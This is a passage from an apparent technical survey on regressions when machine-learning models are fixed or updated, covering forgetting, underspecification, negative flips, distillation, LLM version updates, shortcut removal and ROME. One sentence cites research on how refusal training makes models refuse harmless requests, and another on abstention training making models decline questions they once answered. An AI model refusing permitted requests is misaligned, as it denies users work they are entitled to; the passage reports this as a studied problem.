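where the matrix Σ records which features the old task uses and how strongly. This is simply half the average of (Δ·*x*)² over the old task's inputs. It equals zero only if Δ has a zero inner product with all of them. When two tasks use separate features, the model can learn the second without forgetting any of the first. When they share a feature and need different weights on it, no update can fully satisfy both.

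Störk finds the same limit on protection as in the spam filter. If each task occupies *r* directions and the features have *D* dimensions, no directions are left for new tasks after about *D* ÷ *r* tasks. His method protects old directions only where the tasks conflict and shares them where the tasks agree. On a sequence of digit-recognition tasks with fixed features, it reached about 98% accuracy with almost no forgetting and without storing old examples. Where the tasks conflicted, it avoided forgetting by learning the new task less fully at first.

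Theory supports two answers to whether fixes are safer between similar tasks or dissimilar ones, depending on what is similar. *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning* (2026) studies models that learn from examples in their input, without any weight change, and finds that later tasks interfere more with an earlier one when they are statistically similar to it, and hardly at all when they are unrelated. *Formalizing Forgetting* (2026) measures similarity by how close the best weights for two tasks are, and its limits on forgetting depend on that distance, the amount of data and the order of the tasks. The spam filter example suggests a way to reconcile these results. Correcting the response to one input strongly affects similar inputs, which helps if they need the same correction and hurts if they don't. The worst case is the friend's email about a real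 prize and the criminal's email about a fake one, because they are nearly identical but need opposite answers.

In a large model, most pairs of inputs barely overlap. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have an inner product about 1/64 as large as if they were parallel. A single edit therefore does almost nothing to a typical unrelated input, but the effects add up. If 64 edits all push that input the same way, they move it as far as one direct edit would. If they push it in random directions, moving it that far takes about 4,096 edits. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026) assumes that the directions are nearly perpendicular and derives a limit on the number of edits that grows with the square root of the dimension. Real inputs aren't random directions, so the ones most like the edited input will be affected much sooner.

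### Neural networks

A neural network isn't linear in its weights, but for a small enough change it behaves almost as if it were. The gradient *g*(*x*) lists how fast the output for *x* changes as each weight changes. If an engineer makes the smallest change that should move the output at *x*ₑ by *d*, the output at *x* moves by approximately

*d* (*g*(*x*ₑ)·*g*(*x*)) ÷ (*g*(*x*ₑ)·*g*(*x*ₑ)).

In the spam filter, the gradient is the email itself, so this is the same formula. ROME, a method for rewriting one fact in a language model, uses a related smallest-change calculation in a single layer. Language models output a probability for every possible next word, so for them the formula uses a table of inner products instead of a single one. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses that version to study why training a model to refuse harmful requests also makes it refuse harmless ones. In principle,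 an engineer can use the formula before making a fix to estimate which test inputs the fix will affect.

The approximation gets worse as the change gets larger. For example, a tiny network might multiply its input by one weight, *a*, and then by another, *b*. With *a* = *b* = 1 and an input of 1, the output is 1 and the gradient is (1, 1). To raise the output to 3, the formula adds 1 to each weight, but the output becomes 2 × 2 = 4. If the target is 1.02, the formula adds 0.01 to each weight and the output is 1.0201, an error of only 0.0001. The error is the product of the two weight changes, so it grows with the square of the correction.

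*A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022) works through a three-layer version of this example. The leftover term after one step depends on the square of a measure of how strongly the training error pushes on the output. This measure is usually small in fine-tuning because the model is already nearly right, so the approximation holds. The approximation should therefore be least reliable when an engineer corrects an answer the model was confidently wrong about.

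The gradients also change during training. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) states that their inner products stay nearly fixed only in very wide networks with a suitable starting point and small training steps, but it cites evidence that the relative influence of one input on others stays roughly stable when language models are fine-tuned. Many networks contain units that output zero until their input passes a threshold. Below the threshold, the gradient through the unit is zero and the formula predicts no effect, but a large enough change can still switch the unit on.

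Störk tested his fixed-feature calculation on networks in which every layer learns. In deeper networks, the correlation between predicted and actual forgetting fell to about 0.4. He also proved a version that is exact for any network, in which forgetting on a perfectly learned task equals half the average squared change in the network's outputs on that task. But this version requires knowing how the outputs changed, so it can only measure the damage after a fix, not predict it.

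Even a small edit may shift a network's internal signals by much more than they normally vary. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports that these signals, in several language models, vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the strongest direction varied about 100 million times as much as the weakest. An edit that shifts a signal by 0.01 has a negligible effect in a direction where the signal normally varies by 10, but where it normally varies by 0.001, the same shift is ten times the variation that later layers usually receive.

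Ren and colleagues show mathematically that weak directions are easy to distort. They also argue that such distortions spread through later layers and damage the model's reasoning, but their mathematics doesn't establish this, and they say explicitly that they don't assume weak directions carry any meaning. Their evidence that edits do harm comes from experiments, in which weight-changing methods consistently damaged core abilities. Looking up the new facts in an external store worked better in every condition they tested.

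### What the training data leave open

The engineer's examples often don't determine what the model should do elsewhere. Two sets of weights for the spam filter, (3, −2, 1) and (7, −6, 1), both get the four emails in the table right. But the first gives the hacked account sending many links a score of 1, and the second gives it −3. If those four emails are her whole test set, she can't tell the two filters apart.

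*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it could return many models that do about equally well on held-out test data. Its simplest example is a model of an epidemic with two unknowns, the rate *β* at which people infect others and the number of days *D* for which they stay infectious. Early on, cases grow at a rate of *β* − 1/*D*, so the early data determine only that difference. For example, *β* = 0.5 with *D* = 5 and *β* = 0.4 with *D* = 10 both give growth of 0.3 a day, but the first pair predicts that 23% of people will be infected at the peak and the second predicts 40%. The paper shows two fits to the same early data whose predicted peaks are orders of magnitude apart.

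They then trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training. On the standard ImageNet test images, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary images was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

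Even on ordinary test images, two copies gave different answers 16% of the time. On ObjectNet, a set of photos of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings, they differed 51% of the time. Copies of a larger classifier, pretrained on far more images, disagreed less often, but still differed on 6% of the ordinary images and 25% of the ObjectNet ones.

Suppose an engineer fixes an error by adding one corrected image to the training set and retraining a ResNet-50 from scratch with a new seed. The new model's accuracy will probably be within a fraction of a point of the old one's, but it may answer 16% of the test images differently, almost entirely for reasons unrelated to the corrected image. Because the two accuracies are about equal, regressions and corrections must roughly cancel out, so regressions can make up at most about 8% of the test images. The true figure is lower because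 some of the disagreements are between two wrong answers.

D'Amour and colleagues also found this problem in a medical system. They trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease, and the copies again differed only in their random choices. Performance varied more between copies on images from a type of camera that wasn't in the training data than on the standard test set. An update could make results worse at a clinic that uses that camera, even if the developer's tests showed no change.

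More test data of the same kind wouldn't help choose between the models, because their average performance on such data is already similar. D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests, which check specific behaviour that the ordinary test set doesn't cover, and training methods that build in the desired behaviour. Both require someone to know what the desired behaviour is.

### Finding weights that satisfy every requirement

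Even if the engineer could list everything that a fix must preserve, she would still have to find weights that satisfy the whole list. Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020) argue in *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard* that this is computationally hard in general.

Each task has a set of weight settings that pass some test on it, such as keeping every error below a limit. A learner that never forgets must always choose a setting in the overlap of all the sets so far. Finding such a setting is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists. If the tasks can produce sets of certain shapes, that decision is provably as hard as the NP-complete problems, for which nobody knows an efficient general method.

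Knoblauch and colleagues also showed that the learner has to remember which settings are still allowed, because a future task could rule out almost any of them. Under some technical conditions, it must be able to reconstruct at least one setting from every group that performs identically on all possible tasks. The researchers think this explains why methods that store old examples and train on them again had proved more reliable than methods that only discourage weights from moving.

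Both results concern a learner that must succeed on any sequence of tasks from a very rich collection. An engineer usually starts with a model that already does well, and she may accept a few regressions, so the results don't show that her fix is hard to find.

The hardness proof also has a problem. To show that even a simple case can be hard, Knoblauch and colleagues give the example of a linear model that must keep every error below a limit. Each training example supplies two inequalities on the weights, and together these describe a polytope, a shape with flat sides. They cite Hans Raj Tiwary's *On the Hardness of Computing Intersection, Union and Minkowski Sum of Polytopes* for the claim that polytopes are hard to intersect. But the paper shows instead that it is hard to list all the corners or sides of the overlap when at least one of the polytopes is given as a list of corners.

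When two sets of weights are each described by a list of inequalities, joining the lists describes their overlap, as Fukuda (2004) explains in *Is there any efficient algorithm to compute the intersection of two polytopes*. Finding a point that satisfies all the inequalities is then a linear programming problem, which computers solve efficiently. So the engineer can find weights for her spam filter, if any exist, provided that she has kept the inequalities. That means keeping the old emails, which is the main obstacle for linear models.

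It is less clear that the problem is hard for neural networks. Knoblauch and colleagues argue that the networks' sets must be at least as hard to intersect as polytopes, but this doesn't prove much if polytopes are easy to intersect. Their theorem also covers tropical hypersurfaces, based on a separate result, so the problem may well be hard for some networks. *The Ideal Continual Learner* says more cautiously that the problem might be NP-hard. Later work, including *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026), still cites the general claim.

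*Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (2022) avoids the difficulty by limiting each weight to a range. The allowed settings for a task then form a box, and the overlap of two boxes is another box, which a computer can find quickly. As long as the weights stay inside the overlap, the old tasks are safe. But many good settings lie outside any one box, so the boxes for two tasks may not overlap even when some setting would suit both. A later section covers other guarantees that researchers have obtained for small networks.

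### What more data can guarantee

*Minimizers of the Empirical Risk and Risk Monotonicity* (2019) proves that some standard learning methods can get worse on average when they receive more training examples. The usual theorems of learning theory don't rule this out, because they only give an upper bound on the error. The bound falls as the data grow, but the error can still rise as long as it stays below the bound.

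In *Monotone Learning*, Bousquet, Daniely and colleagues (2022) showed how to prevent expected error from rising as training examples are added. A learning method is monotone if its expected error with *m* + 1 random examples is never higher than with *m*, whatever the source of the examples. They proved that any method for sorting inputs into a fixed number of classes can be turned into a monotone one. Whether a monotone method can also eventually reach the lowest possible error had been an open question for 25 years when Vladimir Pestov settled the two-class case in 2021.

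We can't quite prevent the expected error from rising by training a new model on more data, comparing it with the old one on fresh examples, and keeping the better of the two. If the new model is worse, there is always some chance that it will look better on the fresh examples, and that chance raises the expected error.

Bousquet and colleagues avoid this problem by deliberately making both models slightly worse, adding random errors to their answers and reducing the error rate they add as the amount of data grows. This reduction improves the method enough to offset the risk of choosing the wrong model. With two classes, they first compare each model with its opposite and keep whichever does better, because random errors would help a model that is wrong more than half the time.

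In theory, the new method loses only a modest amount of accuracy. With *m* examples, it does about as well as the original would with somewhere between *m*/30 and *m* examples, apart from an extra error proportional to √(log *m* ÷ *m*). For 10,000 examples, that extra error is about 0.03 times a constant not given in the theorem. Earlier, *Risk-Monotonicity in Statistical Learning* (Mhammedi, 2020) gave a weaker guarantee that, with high probability, the error would not rise.

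None of this guarantees that the model will keep giving the right answer to any particular input. The error is an average over all inputs, so it can fall even as some right answers become wrong. It is also an average over all the training sets the engineer might have collected, and she has only one. The added noise can make the model give a wrong answer to an input it would otherwise have got right. The theorem also assumes that new examples come at random from the same source as the old ones, whereas corrections come from places where somebody noticed a mistake.

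In *Learning from partial correction*, Dasgupta and Luby (2017) studied a learner that, in each round, shows an expert a random group of *c* answers, such as the driving actions it would take in *c* frames of video. The expert either accepts them all or corrects one that is wrong. The learner then picks a new model that agrees with all the feedback so far, including the accepted answers.

They proved that this works even if the expert chooses the least helpful corrections. With probability 1 − *δ*, the learner will find a model that makes a mistake in at most a fraction *ε* of the groups, after a number of rounds proportional to

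(*c* ÷ *ε*) × log(*H* ÷ *δ*),

where *H* is the number of models it can choose from. With groups of 10, a million possible models, *ε* = 5% and *δ* = 1%, their exact formula gives just under 15,000 rounds.

The choice of correction can greatly affect how quickly the learner improves. In one example, the learner has to find a cutoff between 0 and 1, above which every number should get a "yes". The right cutoff is 0, but the learner starts at 1 and always sees the same *c* evenly spaced numbers. If the expert corrects the most glaring mistake each time, which is the largest number that got a "no", the cutoff moves down only one step per round, and halving the error takes about *c*/2 rounds. Correcting the smallest number instead would fix all the others at once.

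This is much closer to what an engineer wants than a guarantee about averages, because a corrected error never comes back and an accepted answer never breaks. But it depends on the strong assumptions that one of the available models is right about everything and that the learner can find a model that agrees with all past feedback. That search may be hard in a neural network. The bound is also of little use for large models, since log *H* alone is about 11 billion for a network with a billion 16-bit weights. And the guarantee covers only answers that the expert has already seen, so each new model can still break answers that nobody has checked.

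## Retraining a classifier to reduce its errors

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, for example sorting photos by the animal they show. Its owners usually retrain it rather than correct errors one at a time. They collect more data or choose a better network, train a new version, and release it if it makes fewer errors than the old one on a test set. Even then, the new version usually gets some inputs wrong that the old one got right.

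Suppose a model that is right on 92% of inputs replaces one that is right on 90%, and the two models' errors are independent. The new model corrects the old one on 10% × 92% = 9.2% of inputs, but gets 90% × 8% = 7.2% wrong that the old one got right. Accuracy rises by 2 points, although about one input in six has changed between right and wrong. Researchers call these regressions negative flips, so the negative flip rate is 7.2%. A broader term, prediction churn, covers every changed answer, including corrections and changes from one wrong answer to another.

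Real models' errors overlap because some inputs are hard for all of them. Yan, Xiong and colleagues introduced the negative flip rate in *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) and measured it on ImageNet, a collection of photos in 1,000 classes. They trained a small classifier, ResNet-18, twice, and got error rates of 30.24% and 30.29%. If the errors had been independent, replacing the first model with the second would have caused regressions on 21.1% of the test images. The actual negative flip rate was 6.44%, about 30% of that. In the example above, the same proportion would give regressions on about 2.2% of inputs and corrections on 4.2%.

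### Why two identical training runs disagree

The two ResNet-18 models differed only in random choices, such as the starting weights. Like the copies that D'Amour and colleagues trained, they were about equally accurate but got different photos wrong. Ordinary training does not favour a model whose errors match the old one's.

Using a bigger network doesn't eliminate regressions. Two copies of ResNet-152 were both right on 78.3% of the ImageNet test images but differed on 10.4% of them, so swapping one for the other would cause regressions on about 5.2% without improving overall accuracy. Going from AlexNet, a much weaker network from 2012, to ResNet-152 removes many errors but still causes regressions on 3% of the images. Starting both runs from the same pretrained weights doesn't help much either. When Yan and colleagues did this with photos of plants and animals, the negative flip rate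 was 7.77%.

It is also hard to tell in advance which images will flip. The predictions for those that did were more uncertain than average, but many equally uncertain predictions stayed correct.

### How a better model can leave its users worse off

In an invented example, a model reads 100 X-rays. It gets all 90 ordinary ones right and all 10 blurred ones wrong. A doctor who has worked with it for a year knows this, so she reads the blurred ones herself, and together they make no mistakes. An update then raises the model's accuracy from 90% to 92%, but it now makes four errors on blurred images and four on ordinary ones. The doctor still checks only the blurred images, so she misses the four errors on ordinary ones.

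Gagan Bansal and colleagues argued in 2019 that people who work with a model form expectations about when they can trust it, and that developers should consider those expectations when they update it. *Backward-Compatible Prediction Updates* (Träuble, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) repeats Bansal and colleagues' example of a car's autopilot. Drivers learn when they can safely switch it on, and an overnight update can make that knowledge wrong.

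Träuble and colleagues add that better average accuracy doesn't help a user whose own results get worse. For example, a photo app's new model may tag more pictures correctly across all users, but cause some users' searches to fail where they used to work. Retraining can also cause problems for other programs that depend on the old model's particular answers, as in the coupled systems that Sculley and colleagues described.

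The doctor could learn the new pattern of errors, but she would need time and some way of noticing the mistakes, and the next update might change the pattern again. The argument is weaker when users never knew where the old model failed, because they have no useful habits to lose.

### Positive-congruent training

Yan and colleagues wanted a new model that copies the old one where it was right and is free to differ where it was wrong. They started from distillation, a method of training one model to reproduce another's outputs. For each training image, they added this penalty to the usual loss, the quantity that training reduces:

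(*α* + *β* × [old model right]) × ½ ‖new scores − old scores‖².

Focal distillation penalizes the new model for departing from the old model's scores, which are the numbers a network computes for each class before it turns them into probabilities. The penalty has weight *α* + *β* on images that the old model classified correctly and *α* on the rest. With *α* = 1 and *β* = 5, it is six times as heavy on images that the old model got right.

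The table shows the results of retraining ResNet-18 with different weightings. The old model's error rate was 30.24%, and the share of corrections can be calculated from the other two columns.

| Weight on images the old model got wrong / right | New error rate | Regressions | Corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 0 (ordinary retraining) | 30.29% | 6.44% | 6.39% |
| 0 / 1 | 31.52% | 5.25% | 3.97% |
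| 1 / 1 (ordinary distillation) | 31.12% | 3.90% | 3.02% |
| 1 / 6 (focal distillation) | 30.47% | 2.35% | 2.12% |
| 1 / 21 | 33.55% | 6.94% | 3.63% |

Focal distillation cut regressions by nearly two thirds and raised the error rate by only 0.18 points. Training the new model to copy the old one only on images the old one had classified correctly worked much less well. Yan and colleagues explain that the new model needs examples of the old one's behaviour on all the images to learn it.

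But corrections also fell by two thirds. This did almost no harm in the experiment, because the two networks were equally good and there was no improvement to lose. In a real upgrade from ResNet-18 to the larger ResNet-50, focal distillation reduced regressions from 4.89% to 2.90% of images and corrections from about 9.3% to 6.8%. The owners would lose about 1.2 corrections for each regression they avoided.

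Avoiding regressions meant losing many more corrections when the new model had both a larger network and more training data. Ordinary retraining then gave an error rate of 23.81%, with regressions on 3.56% of images. Focal distillation lowered regressions to 2.34%, but its error rate was 28.56%, so it lost between four and five corrections for each regression it avoided. That may still be acceptable for the doctor, but it probably isn't for most photo apps.

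Adding classes is harder still. When the new model had to recognise 1,000 classes instead of 500, regressions on the original 500 were 8.05% without treatment and 7.07% with focal distillation. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) explains that new classes take up room between the existing ones, which pushes the old classes closer together. A small shift in a boundary can then flip even an answer the old model gave confidently.

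### Ensembles, interpolation and keeping the old model

If random choices in training cause many of the flips, averaging over those choices should reduce them. An ensemble does this by averaging the outputs of separately trained models. Yan and colleagues replaced one ensemble of 16 ResNet-18 models with another and found regressions on only 1.70% of images. This is partly because ensembles make fewer errors, but regressions kept falling as the researchers added models, well after accuracy had levelled off. However, running 16 models takes 16 times as much computation as running one, and the old system must already be an ensemble.

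Another option is to keep the old model running beside the new one and choose between their answers. In *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction*, Adam, Haibe-Kains and Goldenberg (2023) compared this with the alternatives by training a model on some of the data, training another after adding more, and counting regressions. Every method in their table kept the accuracy of ordinary retraining.

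| Method | Regressions, small photos (CIFAR-10) | Regressions, film reviews (IMDB) |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain from scratch | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Retrain from the old weights | 5.4% | 3.9% |
| Distillation | 4.4% | 5.0% |
| Ensembles of up to seven models | 2.2% | 3.2% |
| Take the more confident model's answer | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Take the new answer only if it passes two confidence tests | 2.0% | 2.2% |
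| Train a small network to combine both outputs | 0.6% | 2.0% |

One test compares the two models' confidence in their final answers, and the other compares their average confidence during training. If the new model is less confident on either test, the system keeps the old answer. A rule that only picks between the two answers can never cause more regressions than the new model alone, though it can discard some of the new model's corrections. The small combining network has no such guarantee, so Adam and colleagues penalised it for departing from the old model. All these methods run two models for every input, which doubles the computation needed for each answer.

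The owners can also make the rule stricter when new errors do more harm. Träuble and colleagues use all the models' answers so far to estimate how likely each label is to be correct. If a new error does ten times as much harm as a correction does good, their rule changes a stored tag from "truck" to "deer" only when "deer" is more than ten times as probable. The method doesn't need correct labels for the user's photos, which the company may not be allowed to look at.

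Interpolation avoids the cost of a second model. Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, fine-tuned the old model on the enlarged data and then moved its weights part of the way back:

final weights = *α* × old weights + (1 − *α*) × new weights.

The spam filter from the previous section shows why this can work. The plain fix moved its weights further than necessary, from (1, −2, 1) to (2, −1, 1), which caught the hacked account's prize email but also sent the colleague's links to the spam folder. With *α* = 0.25, the weights are (1.75, −1.25, 1). The prize email scores 0.5 and is still marked as spam, while the colleague's email scores −0.05 and returns to the inbox. Any *α* between 0.2 and 0.5 classifies both correctly.

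Schumann and colleagues tested interpolation on three sets of short texts, including requests to a virtual assistant and questions from bank customers. It reduced regressions by up to a factor of three, and in all but one of the experiments, some value of *α* reduced them while keeping the new model's accuracy. The method works only if the old and new networks have the same structure, so it can't be used when moving to a larger network.

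None of these methods removed every regression. To look for one reason within a single training run, Adam and colleagues trained a small network on 1,000 photos of house numbers. They computed each change to the weights so that, to a first approximation, it would not raise the loss on any photo. This prevented many errors on photos the network had classified correctly in the previous pass through the data, but some still occurred, even though the network eventually classified all 1,000 photos correctly.

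A classifier can lose a correct answer during training even while its loss on that example falls, because the loss depends only on the probability of the right class. If that probability rises from 0.40 to 0.42 while a wrong class rises from 0.39 to 0.43, the loss improves but the answer becomes wrong. Adam and colleagues concluded that eliminating flips between training passes is infeasible even on small datasets. Their finding doesn't apply directly to flips between two released versions, which an owner can always avoid by keeping the old answers. But it helps explain the limits of distillation, since a new model can match an old answer at one point in training and lose it later.

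### Updates to language models

Companies often fine-tune a general language model for one task, such as summarising conversations, and repeat the fine-tuning on the new model when the developer releases one. Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, measured how this affects individual answers.

| Update | Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Regressions, share of all items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
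| Llama 1 to Llama 2 | Choosing the likeliest continuation | 72.7% | 72.9% | 10.3% |
| Phi 1.5 to Phi 2 | Choosing the likeliest continuation | 69.8% | 78.0% | 3.1% |
| Llama 1 to Llama 2 | School mathematics | 24.5% | 33.1% | 8.5% |
| Vicuna 1.3 to Vicuna 1.5 | School mathematics | 26.7% | 29.9% | 11.6% |

The update in the first row made about a tenth of the answers better and about a tenth worse, so the net change was close to zero. The mathematics results look worse if we count only the problems that the old model had solved. Llama 2 failed on 35% of the problems that Llama 1 got right, and Vicuna 1.5 failed on 43% of those that Vicuna 1.3 got right.

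Echterhoff and colleagues also report flips on more than 60% of a task in the most extreme case. That figure almost certainly comes from summarization, where they counted a flip whenever a summary shared even slightly less wording with a human-written one than before. By that standard, replacing a model with an equally good one would count as a regression on about half the summaries, so the figure is weak evidence that right answers were lost.

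MUSCLE aims to reduce regressions by giving the new fine-tuned model a further round of training. Where the model being trained predicts the next word fragment correctly, training pulls it towards the new model's original output, and where it predicts wrongly, towards the old model's. For the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, this reduced regressions on the continuation task from 10.3% to 6.1% and raised accuracy from 72.9% to 79.5%. Higher accuracy alone would have removed some regressions, but they also fell from 52% to 41% of the number expected if the old and new models' errors were independent. MUSCLE had little effect where the new model was already much better than the old one, and regressions on the same task rose slightly for the update from Phi 1.5 to Phi 2.

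Newer language models still fail on some problems that their previous versions solved. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) studied five updates to open models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. On a standard programming test, the old model solved 43 to 125 problems, depending on the update, and the new one failed on 10 to 17 of those. In another test, Qwen2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but Qwen3 chose the howler monkey.

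Sheng and Lu looked for a signal that would let a company send risky questions back to the old model. No signal was best for every update. The new model's confidence worked best for multiple-choice questions and easier mathematics. For harder mathematics and programming, adding a comparison of the probabilities that the old and new models gave to the same text helped more often.

A new version of a model can get worse at whole categories of work. *AutoLab* (2026) compared successive models from four companies on 36 long research and engineering tasks. Three of the new models did better overall, but Qwen 3.6 Plus did worse than Qwen 3.5 Plus. The newer Qwen model still scored well on developing models, but its scores fell to zero or nearly zero on programming graphics chips and optimising systems. MiMo v2.5 Pro improved overall but got worse at programming graphics chips.

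Some apparent regressions in language models are due to chance, because many models answer differently each time. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 solved 91.3% of general agent tasks at least once in three attempts but only 75.2% all three times. A model that solves a task half the time will appear to regress in a quarter of comparisons between two of its own runs. Sheng and Lu avoided this variation by always taking the model's most probable next word, which makes the answers repeatable but doesn't show how often users would get them.

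Researchers now count negative flips for other kinds of change. *RAGFlip* (2026) counts the search queries that get worse when a company replaces the program that finds documents for a language model. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) applies the measure to teaching a model to decline questions it can't answer, which may also make it decline questions it used to answer correctly.

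### Removing one shortcut at a time

An engineer who knows why a model fails can retrain it to remove the cause. Often the cause is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data only by accident. For example, a model trained on photos of cows in fields may learn to recognise grass instead of cows, and then miss a cow on a beach.

In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when a model has learned several shortcuts and engineers remove only one. They built a dataset, UrbanCars, in which a model must tell city cars, such as sedans, from country vehicles, such as trucks. Each picture shows a vehicle pasted onto a background, with another object beside it. In training, the background matches the vehicle 95% of the time, and so does the object. A sedan usually appears in an alley next to a fire hydrant, and a truck on a forest road next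 to a cow. Only 0.25% of the training pictures have both a mismatched background and a mismatched object.

Some retraining methods need each training picture to have a label for the background, the object or both. The table shows the results for one of these methods, DI. The last three columns give the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when cues don't match the vehicle.

| Training | Accuracy on the usual mix | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
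|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| DI, background labels | 94.7% | +2.2 | −27.0 | −25.2 |
| DI, object labels | 94.2% | −36.1 | +2.8 | −35.8 |
| DI, both labels | 89.0% | −2.2 | −1.0 | +0.4 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7% | −2.1 | −2.7 | −5.9 |

With labels for the background alone, DI removed the background problem, but accuracy on pictures with only a misleading object fell from 86% to 68%. With labels for the object alone, DI reduced the object problem but made the background problem worse. Three other methods that used such labels showed the same pattern.

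Methods that identify the shortcut automatically did no better. Several of them train a model briefly and use its mistakes to infer which cue it relies on. The model relied mostly on the background after one pass through the data, but the object mattered more after a second pass. A method that used the mistakes from the first pass therefore reduced the model's reliance on the background but increased its reliance on the object, and one that used the mistakes from the second pass did the reverse.

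Li and colleagues also found a shortcut in ImageNet that apparently nobody had noticed. Many training photos of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters. When they put a similar watermark on all the test images, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, partly because it mistook other objects for cartons. They report that training against reliance on texture or background strengthened the watermark shortcut, but the evidence for this is thin and much less convincing than the UrbanCars results. The watermark raised accuracy on real cartons by 30 points without this training and 36 points with it, but ImageNet has only 50 test images of cartons, so the difference is three photos.

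Last Layer Ensemble trains several final layers on top of one shared network. One is trained on pictures with swapped backgrounds, another on pictures with swapped objects, and another on unaltered pictures. A further layer estimates which kind of alteration a new picture resembles and weights the others accordingly. On UrbanCars, this removed most of the background and object problems and lowered ordinary accuracy by only 0.9 points. But engineers have to know what the shortcuts are and be able to alter each of them in the training pictures.

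### Lost support

*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) explains the effect with a simple linear model. Each cue adds to the right class's score when it matches the label and subtracts when it misleads, and the model is right if the total is positive. Suppose the vehicle itself has a weight of 2, the background 4 and the object 3.

| Picture | Original score | Background removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|
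| Both cues match | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| Background misleads | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Object misleads | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Both mislead | −5 | −1 | 2 |

Once the model ignores the background, it misclassifies pictures with a misleading object. The object still counts for 3, as before, but the background no longer outweighs it. A fix can therefore cause a new failure without making the model rely more on anything. This differs from Li and colleagues' account, in which a model relies more on one shortcut as it relies less on another.

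In Alavi's model, removing another shortcut never lowers the worst score (here it rises from −5 to −1 to 2), even though some groups of pictures get worse scores. Engineers need to remove only enough shortcuts for the real cue to outweigh the rest combined, so they don't have to find every one. They can do this with the fewest removals by starting with the strongest.

Alavi tested these predictions on photos of birds pasted onto land or water, some with a watermark. Training against the background shortcut lowered accuracy on pictures with only a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%. Training against the watermark shortcut lowered accuracy on pictures with only a misleading background from 91.9% to 86.2%. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 66.5% in both cases, and reached 98.2% when training covered both shortcuts.

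A harder test used photos of cats and dogs with four artificial cues, such as a coloured tint. Of the statistically significant changes in accuracy, 97.6% went in the predicted direction. One prediction failed. Once all of a picture's misleading cues had been removed, removing others should not have reduced accuracy, but it fell by 8.5 points on average, apparently because the model had needed the remaining cues to classify animals it couldn't otherwise recognise.

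Alavi's remedy, PEEL, proposes edits to the training pictures, such as a new background, and checks whether each kind of edit changes the model's scores more than a harmless one does. People or other models inspect a sample to check that the edits haven't altered the animal or vehicle. PEEL then retrains the model on edited pictures and looks for further shortcuts. On UrbanCars, PEEL raised accuracy on the worst group from 20.0% to 94.1%, compared with 86.9% for the best method that used shortcut labels.

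Inspecting the edits matters because a few bad ones can undo the fix. Alavi trained a classifier on bird photos to stop it from relying on the background, and deliberately swapped in the wrong kind of bird in 5% of the edits without changing the label. Accuracy on the worst group dropped from 93.4% to 63.4%.

PEEL's best results also relied on exact editing tools, which exist because researchers had assembled these pictures from separate pieces. When a generative model made the edits instead, accuracy on the worst group in UrbanCars reached only 72.0%. Between 14% and 43% of the edits that passed inspection actually changed the background from one type to the other. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photos in which hair colour is correlated with gender, PEEL with generated edits did slightly worse than ordinary training.

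## Rewriting one fact in a language model

Model editing tries to change one of a model's answers and leave all the others alone, whereas retraining changes the whole model and aims to improve its average performance. The usual test case is a single fact, such as the city where the Space Needle stands. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). ROME is a locate-then-edit method, in which researchers first look for the part of the network that supplies the fact and then rewrite the weights there.

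### Causal tracing

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts the next one. It computes a long list of numbers for each token, called the token's state, and every layer updates that state in two ways. An attention module brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small feed-forward network transforms the state. Information never flows from later tokens to earlier ones. The model predicts the next token from the last token's state after the final layer.

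To find which states carry a fact, Meng and colleagues run the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown".

1. In the clean run, the model works normally and answers "Seattle". The program saves every state.
2. In the corrupted run, the program adds random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle" before the first layer. The probability of "Seattle" collapses. In an example from Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, it falls from 92.3% to 0.1%.
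3. The third run has the same noise, but at one token and one layer the program puts back the state it saved from the clean run. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that state carried something the answer depended on.

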